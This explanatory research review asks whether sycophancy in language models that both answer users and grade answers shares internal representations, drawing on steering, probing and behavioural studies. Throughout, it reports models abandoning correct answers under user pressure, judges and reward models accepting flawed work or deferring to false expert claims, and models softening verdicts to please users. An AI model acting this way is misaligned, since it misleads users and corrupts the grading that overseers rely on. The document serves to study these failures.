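# Sycophancy inside language models that both talk to users and grade answers: do the two roles share internal representations?

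## The two roles and what it would mean for them to share a representation

Sycophancy in large language models means favouring a user's approval or stated view over what the model would otherwise judge true or good. Researchers have studied it mostly in chatbots that answer people. The same models also do a lot of grading. They mark exam answers, decide whether an automated agent has finished its task, and supply the scores from which other models learn. Whatever makes a model agree with its users may also make it a lenient or easily swayed grader. Testing this requires looking inside the model and carefully defining what would count as the two roles sharing a representation.

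Suppose a student asks a model for help wording a proof and says, "I think this proof is right," but one step does not follow. The model can point out the error or only improve the wording. Later, the university's marking software sends the same model the same proof with a rubric and asks for a score. The model is in the assistant role when it answers a user in the conversation, as it does with the student, and in the evaluator role when it scores, ranks or accepts an answer, as it does for the marking software. The two roles are already used together in practice. *BrokenMath* (2025), a benchmark that gives models false theorems and records whether they detect the error, uses a second language model to check the resulting proofs. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) point out that a tutoring system may use one underlying model as both tutor and assessor, and they alter graders with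 persona vectors, which are internal directions for character traits.

Evaluators are language models of two types, LLM judges and reward models. An LLM judge is prompted to give a score or verdict on a text, which it writes in words or digits, much as it would write a reply. A reward model has an added output that gives each response a single number. Developers use those numbers to train other models, making high-scoring responses more likely.

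### Deference, leniency and reward for agreement

People call a grader sycophantic for at least three different reasons, and each calls for its own measurement.

Deference is the change in a verdict caused by someone's stated opinion of the answer being graded. Measuring it takes two runs on the same answer:

deference = P(accept | opinion stated) − P(accept | no opinion)

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Grounded but Not Immune* on judges that had tools for inspecting an agent's finished work. They falsely told each judge that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the one the judge gave without this claim. The claim overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task. A much weaker remark, from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work, overturned about one in ten. In one example, the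 judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived safely but still graded the job as a failure.

Leniency is a general tendency to give high scores or accept answers, whether or not anyone has stated an opinion. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven LLM judges with mathematicians on university-level proofs. One judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%.

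Reward for agreement is an evaluator's preference for responses that agree with the user they address. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, each on questions where it had given its highest reward to the right answer. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion to the user's message, the models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The top figure comes from an older model built on DeBERTa and probably overstates that model's preference for agreement, because any suggestion seems to upset its ranking. When the user suggested the *right* answer, the model picked it only 60% of the time, although it had ranked all of these questions correctly without a suggestion. The newer models have this problem far less, and one of them, from the Allen Institute for AI, still favoured the user's wrong answer 58% of the time.

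Evidence for one of these is poor evidence for another. A judge that accepts nine proofs in ten, regardless of what anyone has said about them, is lenient but not deferential, because the subtraction used to measure deference removes the judge's habits. Deference can also make a judge less lenient. On four of their five datasets, Brown and colleagues found that notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success did, so deference made the judge too harsh more often than too lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) uses the term "agreeableness bias" for a judge's habit of accepting right and wrong answers alike, which is confusing because the judge has nobody to agree with and is only being lenient.

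Rewarding agreement is different because the user addresses the opinion to the assistant, within the conversation being evaluated, rather than to the evaluator. A reward model might prefer agreeable replies because the people whose choices it was trained on preferred them, yet give a reply the same score whether or not a note says that an expert admired it. An assistant trained on scores that favor agreement may well become sycophantic, but that effect of training does not show that the assistant and the reward model share internal representations. They may not even be built from the same base model.

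### Directions, steering and ablation

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token position has a list of numbers called its activation. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. *VIAS* (2026), a study of steering models towards an organisation's values, describes these activations as a running representation that every layer reads from and writes to, which is why editing them changes what the model does next.

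Much of this research treats a property of the text or of the model's behaviour as a direction in the space of activations. The usual recipe starts with two sets of examples, one with the property and one without, say flattering replies and candid replies to the same questions. The researcher records the activations for both at one layer, averages each set and subtracts:

v = mean(h+) − mean(h−)

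Here h+ stands for activations from examples with the property and h− for those from examples without it. A direction then has several uses. As a probe, a simple classifier, it gives each new activation a score, the dot product w·h, where w is the probe's own direction; a high score predicts that the property is present. Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

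The number α sets how hard to push, and a negative α pushes the other way. Ablation removes the direction. For a v rescaled to length one,

h' = h − (v·h)v

which leaves the activation with no component along v. Fein and colleagues apply the same operation to reward models, just before the step that turns the activation into a score.

We can do all this by hand if each activation has only two numbers. Suppose the flattering replies average (4, 5) and the candid ones (1, 1). Then v = (3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new activation h = (2, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along this direction. Steering with α = 0.5 gives (2, 1) + (1.5, 2) = (3.5, 3), which raises the component to 4.5. Ablation gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose component is zero. The average candid reply has a component of 1.4, so ablation has pushed the activation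 somewhat past ordinary candour. Anyone who interprets ablation as restoring a neutral state should check where the candid examples lie.

Sparse autoencoders offer a finer set of directions. Researchers train these networks to approximate each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each direction dᵢ is a feature and fᵢ measures how strongly it is active. Ablating a feature means subtracting its term from h. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 16,384 features for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B.

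### Three senses of "shared"

Using one set of weights to talk to users and grade answers does not guarantee that the two roles share representations, because the same weights can handle two tasks through quite different activations. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) warn that shared parameters do not imply shared mechanisms in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, a study of models that generate both images and text from the same weights. Claims that a model "represents" something also vary in strength. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, notes that such claims range from being able to extract a correlated signal to being able to steer the model by editing that signal.

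The weakest claim is that the same information is readable in both roles. To test it, one probe would be trained on conversations and another on grading prompts, each to tell whether the user thinks the proof is right. Both could easily succeed, because the student's remark is in the prompt and a model that carries its input forward at all will probably carry the remark too. Probes can also do well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that researchers introduced control tasks with random labels for this reason. It also stresses that a model may not rely on a readable feature when it predicts the next word.

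Each role's probe can read the student's opinion perfectly even if the two directions are unrelated, as when the opinion moves the activation along (1, 0) in conversation and along (0, 1) in grading. The claim that the directions are aligned is therefore stronger than the claim that the opinion is readable in both roles. The standard measure of alignment is the cosine of the angle between the directions, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposites. Two random directions in a large space are nearly at right angles. The squared coordinates of a vector of length one in d dimensions sum to 1, so each averages 1/d. If the axes are rotated so that one lies along a second vector, the cosine between the two vectors is the first vector's coordinate on that axis, which has a typical size of 1/√d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model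 Agents* (2026) sets out this derivation. For 4,096 dimensions, the typical size is 1/64, or about 0.016.

A cosine above 0.016 is weak evidence of a shared representation, because directions for real concepts are not random and tend to be more similar to one another than random directions are. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computed directions for 1,036 concepts and found that the one for warmth against coldness had a median cosine of 0.163 with all the others, roughly ten times that chance value. A cosine of 0.15 between a conversation direction and a grading direction might therefore mean only that both come from the same model. Better reference points are the cosine with unrelated concepts in that model and the agreement between two estimates of the same direction from separate halves of the data, which the study also measured. The cosine also depends on which layers the directions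 come from. In four models, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared steering directions with their own counterparts at nearby layers and found a cosine of about 0.5 two layers away and close to chance eight layers away. Comparing a direction from layer 12 in one role with one from layer 20 in the other would therefore show almost no similarity even if the two roles shared a representation.

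The strongest claim is that a single direction causally affects behaviour in both roles. Adding or removing it would change how readily the model endorses the student's proof in conversation and the mark it gives the proof as a grader. Researchers can test this through cross-role transfer, by extracting the direction in one role and adding or removing it in the other.

### Why reading a direction and acting on it come apart

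Aligned directions can still fail this causal test, because the direction that best detects a property is often a poor one for changing it. In the worked example, suppose that individual activations scatter around their averages, independently in each coordinate, with variance 1 in the first and 16 in the second. The best probe gives less weight to the noisier coordinate by dividing each coordinate's difference by its variance. This gives (3/1, 4/16) = (3, 0.25), a direction whose cosine with v is only 0.66. If the scatter is bell-shaped, a random flattering activation scores higher than a random candid one 99% of the time along this probe and 86% of the time along v. Now suppose that the later layers use only the second coordinate when the model chooses between flattery and candour. A step of length one moves that coordinate by 0.8 along v but by only 0.08 along the probe. Two roles could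 therefore have nearly identical probes of this kind, and steering with them would have almost no effect in either role.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a continuous family of directions,

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ v

where Σ records how examples of one class scatter, I is the identity matrix and λ works as a dial. At low settings the scatter counts for a lot and the result is a discriminating probe; at high settings it drops out and leaves the mean difference v. To keep the contest fair they compared all directions at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. Probing did best at a low setting, where a random positive example outscored a random negative one 96–98% of the time, against 60–89% for the mean difference. Steering did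 best much nearer the mean difference. The separation held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

How much it matters if we confuse the two depends on the concept. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe moved the model's preference for the true answer only 21–64% as far as steering with the mean difference did. For positive versus negative sentiment, the probe steered about as well as the mean difference, though Sadeghi and Becker attribute much of that exception to using different texts for probing and steering. They did not test sycophancy, and they gave the models plain text without the usual chat formatting, so the experiment doesn't clearly represent either role. I still expect the distinction to matter for sycophancy, because the geometry behind it is not specific to truthfulness.

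Features from sparse autoencoders show a similar gap. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by how much weight a probe for true and false statements gave them, and separately by how sensitive the model's own answer was to them. The tops of the two lists overlapped by about 12%. Ablating features on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for an equal number ranked highly only by probe weight and 1% for random features. On conflicts between instructions, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that the direction with the cleanest separation raised the study's compliance score only from 0.132 to 0.156, while an average of several narrower probes raised it to 0.530.

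Alignment between steering directions does not guarantee causal transfer either. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied models in the assistant role. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as the supposed view of a Stanford professor, and steered them to mention the hint in their written reasoning. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors built from different question sets pointed in moderately similar directions but had almost no effect on two of the three sets. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector from one set worked on the others even though it did not align with their vectors. The Gemma result suggests that causal transfer can occur without alignment, and so that the three senses of "shared" are not strictly ordered. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the Gemma vector came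 from an early layer, and directions at different depths tend to have low cosines anyway.

What decides whether a given push works in a given place? Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of a small push along v into a product:

effect ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

J translates a small change in the activation into changes in the model's scores for possible next tokens, and r marks the tokens that express the concept. The spread σ and the correlation are computed over the model's current predictions. The first factor, capacity, measures whether the change reaches the output. The second, responsiveness, measures whether the concept's tokens are neither very unlikely nor already certain. The third, correlation, measures whether the change favours those tokens over others. Across 50 concepts and four models, low capacity cut the effect by 84% and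 low responsiveness cut it by 95%, while a poor correlation could reverse it. The most effective direction for a given concept also changed with the surrounding text, and in most of the models the directions for different passages had a cosine similarity below 0.2.

When a model grading an answer has put nearly all its probability on the score "2", steering it along a direction can change the score very little, even if the same direction would visibly soften its tone with a student. If a direction extracted from conversation fails to change the score, the two roles could use different representations, or the grading prompt could already have settled the answer. Testing a direction extracted from grading helps separate these explanations. If that direction changes the score and the conversation direction does not, the failure is some evidence against a shared representation.

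Zeng and colleagues used this kind of comparison between text and images, and it translates readily:

recovery = (effect on grading of the conversation direction) / (effect on grading of the grading direction)

A recovery of 1 means that the borrowed direction works as well as the native one. In UniAR, one of the three models tested, borrowed directions had an average recovery of 0.84 on images and 0.74 on text at the middle layers. Some directions transferred much better one way than the other. Averaged over all three models, a direction for object size had a recovery of 1.12 from text to images but 0.32 from images to text. A researcher who finds that a sycophancy direction taken from conversation has no effect on grading would therefore still have to test a direction taken from grading on conversation.

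## How the same models behave when answering users and when grading

If one internal direction drives both agreement with users and generous grading, its effects should be visible in models' behaviour. The most useful experiments keep the content fixed and vary how it is presented to the model. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tests eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek to see whether a counterargument persuades a model more when it comes from a user than when it appears beside the model's own answer for comparison.

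### One counterargument, two settings

The researchers drew 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five datasets covering common sense, logic, medicine and general academic knowledge. Each model answered with written reasoning, and the researchers paired its answer with a conflicting one from a different model, also with reasoning. The original answer was right in roughly half of the pairs, and the conflicting answer was right in the rest. In the assistant role, the model received the reasoning for the conflicting answer as the user's next message and chose a final answer. In the evaluator role, the same model saw the question and both answers in one prompt and picked the more accurate answer.

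On average, the models sided with the challenger in 56.1% of pairs in conversation and 43.6% when judging. A perfect model would switch about half the time in either role, so these averages aren't very informative on their own. Separating mistaken switches from corrections is more useful.

| Model | Gave up a right answer: conversation | Gave up a right answer: judging | Accepted a right correction: conversation | Accepted a right correction: judging |
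|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% | 16.3% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 56.1% | 80.3% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% | 89.1% | 71.3% |
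| Average | 45.2% | 31.1% | 66.4% | 55.7% |

Seven of the eight models gave up correct answers more often in conversation, though the difference for DeepSeek-V3 was not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini gave them up significantly less often in conversation.

Conversation made the models readier to accept good and bad challenges alike. Signal detection theory has a measure that separates this readiness from the ability to tell the two apart:

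d′ = z(acceptance rate when the challenge is right) − z(acceptance rate when it is wrong)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, and a d′ of zero means the model cannot tell right challenges from wrong ones. The averages in the table give a d′ of 0.64 for judging and 0.54 for conversation. In conversation, the models were slightly worse at telling the two apart, but mostly they became more willing to accept challenges, whether right or wrong. A push towards agreement would have this effect, whatever its source inside the model.

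Conversation differs from grading in more than the presence of a user, because the model has already committed to an answer in an earlier turn and the challenge comes last. The wording of the challenge also mattered more than the change of role. The rebuttals in the table were neutral in tone and avoided phrases such as "I think". When Kim and Khashabi cut the neutral rebuttal down to the bare alternative answer, 24.1% of answers changed. When the user instead wrote "The answer should be C", again with no reasoning, 84.5% changed. Wording alone therefore made a difference of 60 points within the assistant role, compared with 12.5 points between the roles. The judge in this experiment never saw the more assertive wording, so we can't tell from it whether assertiveness sways a grader as much. The false expert reviews that Brown and colleagues showed to judges suggest that it can have some effect.

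The later paper *DialDefer* (Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) removed the user and tested four models only as evaluators. One prompt stated an answer to a question and asked whether the statement was correct. The other attributed the same answer to "Speaker 2" in a short dialogue and asked whether the speaker was correct. The paper's score adds the rise in acceptance of right answers to the rise in acceptance of wrong ones when the prompt changes from the first form to the second. Over 3,244 items, the score was 33.8 points for Qwen-2.5-7B, 29.5 for Gemma-3-12B, 9.0 for GPT-4o mini and about zero for GPT-4o, while average accuracy fell by at most two points. On the same scale, Kim and Khashabi's move from judging to conversation scores about 25 points. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but attributing an answer to a speaker can apparently shift a grader's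 judgments about as much as turning the grader into a conversational partner.

GPT-4o's overall shift of zero includes large shifts in opposite directions. It became much more sceptical of speakers on graduate-level science questions (−53) and much more deferential on real quarrels from Reddit (+58). Across the models, the speaker's label had the largest effect, a swing of 17.7 points, when it distinguished a human from a language model, and the models deferred more to the human. Rabbani and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 2,414 reversed verdicts. In 27% of them, the judge validated people's feelings instead of evaluating the facts, which looks much like how an assistant treats a user. However, a model's written reasons may not be what caused its verdict.

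Some of this movement may have nothing to do with people. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) compares a bare "The answer is X" with the same assertion from a numbered person, from named peers and from a panel of expert professors, and finds that most of the conformity appears without any speaker. Comparing only prompts with and without an opinion therefore mistakes the effect of seeing an answer for deference. Attributing a claim to someone can even weaken its effect. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), recasting new information as something that "someone said" reduced the average shift in the models' probability estimates by 2.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the model. This doesn't contradict the deference to speakers in *DialDefer*, since an anonymous "someone" has little authority. To isolate deference, experimenters need a control with the same answer and no speaker, in both roles.

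### Judging a narrator and replying to one

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared the two roles on material that, unlike multiple-choice questions, has no answer key. It used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 400 posts that defend unpopular opinions. Seven models first evaluated each post as the work of a third party, in response to requests such as "Please evaluate the narrator's actions". The researchers worded the request five ways and took the majority verdict. Each model then received the post alone, as a user's message. GPT-4.1 labelled the stance of every response, and its labels agreed substantially with human annotators' labels.

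When replying to the author, the models withheld between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama-3.3-70B) of the critical judgments they had made as evaluators. Noise can't explain this, because in the six models with agreement figures, a single wording of the evaluation request produced a different verdict on the quarrels from the majority only 3% to 12% of the time. The models were rarely harsher in their replies than in their evaluations (4.0% for Llama, 3.5% for GPT-5 and zero for Claude), but those figures rest on few posts. Claude's zero comes from only about a dozen, since it found fault in 94% of the quarrels as an evaluator.

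On the unpopular opinions, the models softened their disagreement more often than they reversed it. Llama partially agreed with users in 46.8% of the cases where it had disagreed as an evaluator, and GPT-5 took no stance in 17.6% of its own such cases. When the system prompt described the user as lonely, the rate at which models withheld blame in the quarrels rose by a further 12.9 points on average. Li and colleagues gave this information only to models in the assistant role, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would also make evaluators more lenient.

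A weakness of the design is that the evaluator's prompt asks for a judgment, while the user's message contains only the post. A reply that sympathises and offers practical advice without assigning blame counts as clearing the user, even if the model would assign blame when asked. Part of the gap between the two roles therefore comes from asking for a judgment in only one of them.

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, found a much smaller gap when newer models responded to similar quarrels. They presented each situation once in the user's own words and once as a neutral account of other people. An LLM judge, told to ignore tone, then decided which response put more fault on the person who had asked for advice. The score is the share of cases in which the response to the neutral account was harsher, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means no lean either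 way. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, meaning harsher responses to the neutral account outnumbered milder ones by 12 in every 100 cases. The tested models did not grade with a rubric in either version, so the result bears more on the user's stake in the matter than on the evaluator role. Still, it suggests that Li and colleagues' figures overstate how far current models change their actual verdict for the user's sake.

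The lean returned when Isley and colleagues asked the models to be more receptive to the user's perspective. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models wrote their answer first and then softened its wording with a separate tool, the scores barely changed, at 0.48 and 0.50. A request about tone can thus change the verdict when a model produces both together. The same might happen to a grader that writes encouraging feedback before it decides on a score.

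### Instructions that take a claim for granted

The Pander Score seems at first to contradict the finding that models are more critical when someone instructs them to evaluate. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how closely a model's expressed support for a factual claim follows the user's apparent belief. They used 349 claims and had language models write 32 prompts about each, some sceptical and some credulous. LLM judges then estimated the probability that each prompt, and each response to it, seemed to assign to the claim. For each claim, the researchers fitted a line:

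logit(c) = α + β logit(v)

Here v is the user's apparent probability, c is the probability expressed in the response, and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The score is the average β multiplied by 100. Suppose a model gives a claim a 50% probability when the user seems neutral. If the user seems 80% sure, a model with a score of 28 moves to about 60%, and one with a score of 70 moves to about 73%. The score excludes prompts that offered new evidence, since a model ought to respond to evidence.

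All 18 models stayed in the assistant role but received two kinds of prompt. Conversational prompts mostly asked a question about the claim, while instructional prompts assigned a task that presupposed it. Going along with a premise is often harmless, as when someone wants talking points for a debate, so Botas and colleagues kept only instructions where the truth clearly mattered. In their example, a doctor says that a patient's symptoms indicate no serious risk and asks for a report in favour of discharge.

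Every model followed the user's belief more closely under instruction. Claude Fable 5 went from +1 to +19, GPT-5.6 Sol from +7 to +18, Gemini 3.7 Flash from +16 to +65 and GLM-5.2 from +28 to +70. The size of the increase depends on which LLM judge does the scoring. GPT-5.4-mini on its own gives instructional scores 6 to 34 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash, but the ranking of the models hardly changes.

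An instruction to evaluate made models more critical in Li and colleagues' experiment, while an instruction to carry out a task made them more compliant in this one. The results are consistent if what matters is whether the prompt requires the model to assess the disputed claim. A judge choosing between two answers has to assess them, and an assistant answering a factual question usually has to assess the claim too. But an assistant can draft a discharge report without questioning the doctor's premise, or reply to a Reddit post without addressing the author's conduct. On this reading, the experiments agree, but the difference they show is not between the assistant and evaluator roles. Grading is also an instructed task, so a grader might catch an error in the proof it has to score and still miss one in the reference answer that came with the rubric.

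This explanation fits Kim and Khashabi's blunt rebuttals less well. "The answer should be C" directly addresses the disputed point, yet the models gave way to it more than to anything else. A user's assertiveness apparently has its own effect, in addition to the effect of whatever the task leaves unexamined.

### Judges that accept too much

Models can be lenient even when they are asked to grade. *Beyond Consensus* tested 14 LLM judges on feedback that other models had written for 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges had a true-positive rate above 96%, so they accepted nearly all the valid feedback. Their true-negative rate, the share of invalid feedback they rejected, was typically below 25%. Overall accuracy obscures this leniency because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Out of 1,000 pieces, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would accept 888 of the 925 valid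 ones and reject 19 of the 75 invalid ones, for an accuracy of about 91%, compared with 92.5% for a judge that accepted everything.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on computer-use agents, which operate websites and applications on a user's behalf. The judges had to decide whether an agent had completed its task, using 1,019 recorded runs with human verdicts. Of the 284 runs in a harder subset, most were cases on which the human annotators had disagreed, and 70% were failures.

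| Judge | Material | True-positive rate | True-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 14 judges | Code feedback | above 96% | below 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Code feedback | 83.8% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Computer use, all runs | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o | Computer use, all runs | 96.8% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Computer use, all runs | 99.8% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Computer use, hard runs | 69.8% | 69.7% |
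| GPT-4o | Computer use, hard runs | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Computer use, hard runs | 47.7% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Computer use, hard runs | 98.8% | 1.5% |

Accepting an unfinished task as a success was every judge's most common error and accounted for two-thirds of all errors. Across all judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one.

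A low true-negative rate can mean that a judge fails to see errors, or that it needs very little evidence to accept an answer. The measure d′ helps distinguish the two. On the hard runs, GPT-4o has a d′ of 0.38 and Claude Haiku 4.5 has one of 0.32, so they are about equally bad at separating successes from failures. They differ far more in leniency, since GPT-4o accepts nine in ten successes and most failures, while Haiku rejects more than half of the successes. On code feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejects the most invalid feedback, but it may simply be stricter than the other judges rather than more discerning. Its d′ is 1.07, and a judge with a true-positive rate of 96% and a true-negative rate of 25% would score 1.08.

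None of this is evidence of sycophancy yet. The code judges were simply lenient. The computer-use judges are a less clear case, because an agent often ends a failed run by announcing that it has finished. Some of the over-acceptance could therefore be deference to the agent's stated opinion of its own work. Sun and colleagues found that deleting the agent's written thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while rerunning the same judge on the same prompt changed 6–9%. But the deletion also lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, because the text is a record of what the agent did. Deleting only the thoughts changed 11.6% of verdicts. Measuring deference would require removing only the closing claim of success.

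*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* tests both roles in mathematics, with one benchmark for sycophantic grading of solutions and another for "fake tasks", problems whose conditions contradict each other. A model fails a fake task when it treats the problem as sound. GPT 5.2 at high reasoning effort failed in 36.03% of cases, and in 70.24% once the researchers excluded the samples where it was not competent enough. These figures measure problem solving in the assistant role and do not include true-positive or true-negative rates for grading. The same exclusion would be useful in grading experiments, because if a judge cannot find the flaw in a proof even when asked to look for one, its acceptance of the proof is weak evidence of sycophancy.

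The same work found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards responses that people prefer, amplifies sycophancy in reasoning models. This training could make a model both a more agreeable assistant and a more lenient grader, either through one internal change or through several unrelated ones.

### From acceptance rates to internal directions

A language model could use the same sycophancy direction when answering users and when grading, and still accept wrong answers at very different rates. Suppose the log-odds that it accepts a wrong answer are b + s, where s is the contribution of the sycophancy direction and b is everything else. If b is −1, the model accepts 27% of wrong answers when nothing activates the direction. A user's confident remark that raises s to 2 would increase acceptance to 73%, while a reviewer's note in a grading prompt that raises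 s only to 0.5 would increase it to 38%. The lower rates that Kim and Khashabi found for judging are therefore no evidence against a shared direction, because the grading prompt may activate it less.

Matching acceptance rates are no better as evidence that the two roles share a representation. Both rates would be 73% if two unrelated directions, one in each role, each contributed 2. They would also match if the grader had a b of +1 and no sycophancy, because leniency in grading would then produce the same 73% as deference to users.

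Comparing many models gives slightly stronger evidence. Across Kim and Khashabi's eight models, the rate of giving up a right answer in conversation has a correlation of 0.78 with the rate of doing so when judging. But seven of the eight models come from two developers, and a model that is unsure of its answers will be easier to sway in any role. The correlation would be more persuasive if it held after controlling for each model's confidence in its original answer.

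Behaviour can still narrow down what a shared direction might represent. A tendency to please whoever the model is talking to would not by itself explain the *DialDefer* results, because the speaker was a character in the text and someone else asked the question. A tendency to go along with a claim once a person has asserted it, or a general readiness to say that things are correct, would better explain behaviour in both roles. These tendencies should produce different activations for the same prompts, so the next step is to look at what a model represents when a user states an opinion.

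## What probes show about a user's stated opinion

To see where an opinion enters a model's computation, researchers run the same question with and without the opinion and compare the activations layer by layer. A common tool is the logit lens, which treats the activation at a middle layer as though it were the final one:

pₗ = softmax(W · Norm(hₗ))

Here hₗ is the activation after layer l, Norm is the model's final rescaling step, W turns an activation into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, the lens shows which letter the model would pick if it stopped at layer l. The method needs access to a model's weights, so the evidence comes from open models, most of which have 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. Almost all of this evidence concerns the assistant role.

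A probe can tell the two runs apart for reasons that have little to do with sycophancy. The words "I believe the answer is B" appear in only one of them. If the users in the data favour B more often than the other options, the probe may learn the letter. If the users are always wrong, a probe for agreement and a probe for false answers receive the same labels. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) addresses these problems by preparing four versions of each question, with the opinion present or neutralised and with a supplied answer that agrees or disagrees with it. The four versions make a double subtraction possible:

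[h(opinion, agreeing answer) − h(no opinion, agreeing answer)] − [h(opinion, opposing answer) − h(no opinion, opposing answer)]

Each bracket removes effects that depend only on the answer, including its letter and whether it is true. Subtracting one bracket from the other removes effects that depend only on the opinion's wording. If these effects add up, only the match between the answer and the opinion remains. A grading prompt could take the same four forms, with a reviewer's note in place of the user's opinion.

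### Where the opinion takes effect

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven open models from different families: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, OLMoE, Falcon-7B, OPT-6.7B and Pythia-6.9B. They used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic subjects. In the opinion condition, the user's message began with a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a random one of the three wrong options. The models replied with a single letter.

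On average, the models chose the user's wrong option 63.7% of the time (range 46.6% to 95.1%), compared with 25% for random guessing. OPT and Pythia are text predictors with no training as assistants, but since the lowest rate was 46.6%, they must have agreed at least that often. Training a model to please its users therefore can't fully explain the agreement. Some of it may be conformity that occurs even without a speaker, which would affect a grader as well.

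For a closer look at Llama and Qwen, Wang and colleagues rescaled the lens's scores for the four options, so that the leading option always gets 1 and the last gets 0:

DS(x) = (score of x − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

In Llama's first ten layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer stood out. The runs with and without the user's opinion separated at around layers 16 to 19 of 32. The right answer pulled ahead in the run without the opinion, while the user's answer pulled ahead in the run with it and was dominant from about layer 19. The right answer never built up a strong lead in the run with the opinion. As far as the lens can show, the opinion kept the right answer from forming rather than overriding one that the model had already reached.

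A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the two runs' probabilities over all possible next tokens. It stayed near zero until the last layers, well after the preference had shifted. Wang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy has two stages, a shift in preference followed by a deeper change in representation. The measures could account for the delay. DS registers even a very faint preference, since scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 give the same DS values as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The divergence grows only once the probabilities differ substantially. Both measures also depend on the lens, and would miss an opinion that the model carries in a form not yet connected to any output token.

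The causal evidence comes from activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Copying from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47% in the run without the opinion. However, both swaps were at layer 32, Llama's last, where replacing the activation is close to replacing the answer itself. Swaps at layers 16 to 19 would be better evidence of where the opinion takes effect.

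### Claimed expertise and reported opinions

When a grading prompt includes an opinion, it is usually someone else's, such as that of an expert who has reviewed the work or a student who is confident in it. The user seldom states one directly, as in "I believe the answer is B." It therefore matters whether models treat reported opinions as they treat a user's own, and whether the source's authority affects that treatment.

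Wang and colleagues had users introduce themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts before stating the same wrong opinion. Agreement varied by no more than 4.4 points within any model. At Llama's last layer, the average activations for the three levels were very similar, with cosines between 0.90 and 0.997. Their cosines with the average for a bare opinion were between −0.96 and −1.00. Wang and colleagues infer from this that the models do not encode expertise.

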